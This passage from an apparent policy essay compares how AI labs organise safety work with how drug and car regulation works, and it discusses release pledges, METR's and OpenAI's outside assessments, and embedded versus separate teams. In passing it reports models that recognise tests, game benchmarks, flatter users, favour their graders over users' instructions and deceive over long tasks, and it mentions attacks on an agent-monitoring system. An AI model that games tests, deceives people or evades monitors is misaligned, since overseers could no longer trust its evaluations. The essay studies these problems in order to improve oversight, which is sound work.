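| Agreed standard of failure | Yes, a written specification | Partly, since engineers can disagree about which faults are dangerous | For banned posts, but not for a harmful feed | For a few dangers |
| Test before release | Yes | Yes for most parts, less so for self-driving software | Mainly of usage | For known faults, though a model may recognise the test |
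| Legal power to stop | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside inspector | Yes | Yes, mostly after sale | Rarely | Mostly by invitation |
| Liability for harm | Yes | Yes | Growing since the 2026 verdicts | Largely unsettled |

A legal veto would be the easiest of these protections to copy. Congress could require every AI lab to name an official who must approve each model, much as the European Union requires a qualified person to approve each batch of medicine. But the official would have no agreed specification to check the model against. If the sales team told her what a month's delay would cost, she could answer only with her own judgement.

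Liability needs less preparation, because a court can decide afterward that a product was dangerous. A jury decided this about Instagram, although no regulator had defined a safe feed. Liability works badly when nobody can trace the harm to the product, and it may discourage internal research.

Inspection may carry over best. The FDA can cite a drug plant for discarding data or ignoring its quality staff without showing that any tablet was bad. An inspector at an AI lab could, without needing a way to measure alignment, check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, recorded the failures and answered the staff who objected.

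### Finding the tests as well as applying them

A quality analyst starts with a written specification, but an alignment team usually has to work out what to measure, and how, before it can judge whether a model passes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them.

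A team's research agenda therefore limits what it can achieve with the power to stop a launch. Suppose a new model has ten serious faults and the team has good tests for six of them. Even if the team can veto any launch, it will catch at most six with those tests. If managers reward product quality, the team will probably develop its next tests for faults that customers would have reported anyway. More power to act on OpenAI's launch tests wouldn't have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, because none of those tests measured flattery.

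Narrowing an alignment team's agenda does more damage than narrowing a quality unit's, because a quality unit can do its job well for years without new research ideas and an alignment team can't. Car makers are a closer parallel here than drug makers. GM had a procedure for safety defects, but its engineers didn't use it for the ignition switch because they thought stalling was only an annoyance.

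### Release thresholds

Some AI companies have written their own rules about when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is among the best known. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Like a drug specification, the policy tied a model's abilities to a required action, regardless of what users thought of the model.

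Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It argued mainly that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The board approved the change unanimously. Anthropic now commits to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only in narrower circumstances.

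The argument has some merit, because if five labs have similar models and one pauses, its customers can move to the other four, and the most cautious lab may lose influence over the rest. But all five can reason this way, and a promise to match competitors gives no protection if they all lower their standards together. The change also shows how much weaker a company's policy is than a legal requirement such as section 211.22, which a drug maker can't amend to keep up with a faster rival. Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and had warned that it might if others didn't make similar commitments.

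A company can still slow down without such a pledge. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved, so the slowdowns are better evidence that companies respond to visible problems than that they would act on an internal warning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies on published risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and external review. These can expose a bad argument for releasing a model, but an alignment researcher who wants a delay can no longer point to a fixed rule that requires one.

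### Committees, computing power and complaints

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust a right to regular briefings and the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, so the company can no longer pick a lenient reviewer by itself. The new powers don't let the trustees hold back a model, although they could presumably pressure the directors they appoint.

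Reserving computing power for long-term research could protect that research in the weeks before a launch, when everyone wants more chips. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team, which it didn't keep. A similar promise would be more credible if someone outside the company could check it. This seems feasible, because Anthropic has already shown an evaluator how much computing power it uses for different kinds of training. Anthropic also set a goal of launching ambitious "moonshot" safety projects, and reported in April that it had done so. Starting a project is easier than protecting its resources for five years, so the more detailed goals Anthropic has since added will be a better test.

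Companies have also set up channels for employees to report misconduct. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's policy text covers retaliation, breaches of AI safety law, and intentional breaches of company policy on AI safety.

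The policy helps an employee who discovers that a colleague has faked a safety test. It helps less if an employee thinks an approved launch is reckless, because nobody may have broken a rule, though the policy encourages staff to report concerns even when they are unsure. An internal complaints channel also doesn't settle what staff may tell outside evaluators, which was central to Korbak's account of his dismissal.

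### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR carried out the most thorough outside evaluation so far, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models improve twice as fast, alignment teams have half as long to study each stage of progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of METR's work with Anthropic. METR provided the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

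METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of capability, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

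Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR, it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since competitors could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. But it also means the public may see less of the evidence the more important it is.

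METR negotiated some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress should obtain the full version. A committee with legal powers could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

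METR's access also exposed differences between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The public statement was defensible but left a different impression. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

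In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

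METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. Reviewing the company's February report, METR (2026) said it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Outside reviewers have thus found real weaknesses in a company's safety case and said so publicly, but they can't make the company act on them.

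Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. METR is well funded, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building. It could therefore lose its next invitation if it writes a harsh report, a risk that an FDA inspector doesn't face.

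### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a similar programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will take part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements grant narrower access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the lab's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can examine at least one internal model but can't publish results about it. It can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

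This partly addresses the lack of agreed tests, because Transluce is judging the tests as well as the models. An internal team that had spent a year developing an evaluation would have an obvious reason not to call it useless. But a dangerous fault might appear first in an internal model, in which case the committee would know about it and the public wouldn't.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had shown that models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses, which few customers would have discovered from ordinary use.

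Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a launch can't currently tell an assessor in private with ease. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so these limits may be temporary.

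### The White House accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026 had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 they will form their internal safety teams, hire auditors, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the target date for the board committees to meet, each company will also have minimum internal standards for those controls.

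The dates still don't settle who the internal team reports to or how it is appraised, so a lab could meet every deadline with a team that reports to the head of product and earns a bonus for each launch. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so these could differ across all six companies.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because a company that chooses its auditor can usually replace a strict one with a more lenient one. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's earlier promise. A company can therefore probably satisfy the accord while giving assessors less access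 than critics consider useful.

### The case against separation

Putting safety researchers in a separate organisation protects them from product managers, but it can also cut them off from information they need. In the METR assessment, for example, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. They follow AI progress for a living, yet they had been too cautious until they saw Anthropic's internal data, and some of the evidence came from models the public couldn't use. A safety team without that access might have spent the year planning for slower progress.

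Informal contact matters too. Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." A researcher who eats lunch with the people training a model may hear about a test's strange new results weeks before anyone writes a report, and she knows whom to ask for a fix. An isolated team can produce an excellent finding that nobody at the company has the time or knowledge to act on.

Separate teams may also study problems that aren't real. Some critics argue that researchers who worry about superintelligent AI tend to test current models for the failures they imagine it would have. By the critics' account, these researchers give a chatbot two conflicting instructions, watch it disobey one, and report signs of deception or self-interest, when the chatbot may only have reasoned its way through an artificial scenario. Contact with systems in use can correct this, because an engineer who sees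 thousands of ordinary failures can better tell which ones resemble the experiment.

The same critics once thought current models were too inconsistent to carry out a long deception. That view is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations. Their complaint that the experiments are artificial is still reasonable, but a problem can be real before customers encounter it.

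Embedding can distort research in the other direction. A project on controlling a future system that works against its developers can gradually turn into a monitoring tool for this year's coding agent. The tool may be valuable, but the company would have had a commercial reason to build it anyway. Because the project keeps its name and staff, a manager could sincerely report that the long-term work was continuing.

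### Mixed designs

A lab can use different arrangements for different safety staff. It can embed engineers who improve models, bring in independent reviewers to judge those models, and fund research on future systems separately.

The case for embedded engineers rests mostly on evidence from other industries. Drug plants that shared a site with researchers made better products on average, and Facebook's staff could fix the weight on "angry" reactions because they worked close to the ranking system. Neither example shows what happens when an engineer's pay depends on the product. Rewarding her for finding serious faults before launch would give her a reason to look for them, but she might then exaggerate minor ones, so someone outside her team would have to judge how serious each fault was.

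Of the protections tried, independent review has the most direct evidence from AI companies. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in three weeks. If one or two outsiders can do this in three weeks, a review costs little compared with a major launch. The companies' own engineers might eventually have found the same flaws, but the outsiders found them first.

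The reviewers' success also depended on access, so paying and managing reviewers independently matters more than keeping them physically separate. Rotating the individuals from time to time may also help, as with inspectors of medical device plants. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the related danger that an assessor might go easy on a company she hopes to join.

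There is good evidence from biology for funding research separately. HHMI's patient grants were associated with more major discoveries and more changes of research direction. In AI, though, outside researchers often can't study the most advanced models. Giving them the same access as a lab's employees while someone else pays them would address both the lack of access and the pressure of being judged by product quality. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest, but METR used it to measure risk, not to develop ways to supervise a stronger model.

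Outside money would also achieve more on questions that no company has a commercial reason to study, since labs will pay for most work that makes present models behave better. It would therefore be better spent on research into hidden flaws than on more ways to reduce complaints. Such research could take years to show results, as it did at HHMI, but OpenAI's current agreements with Transluce and Apollo last six weeks and four months respectively.
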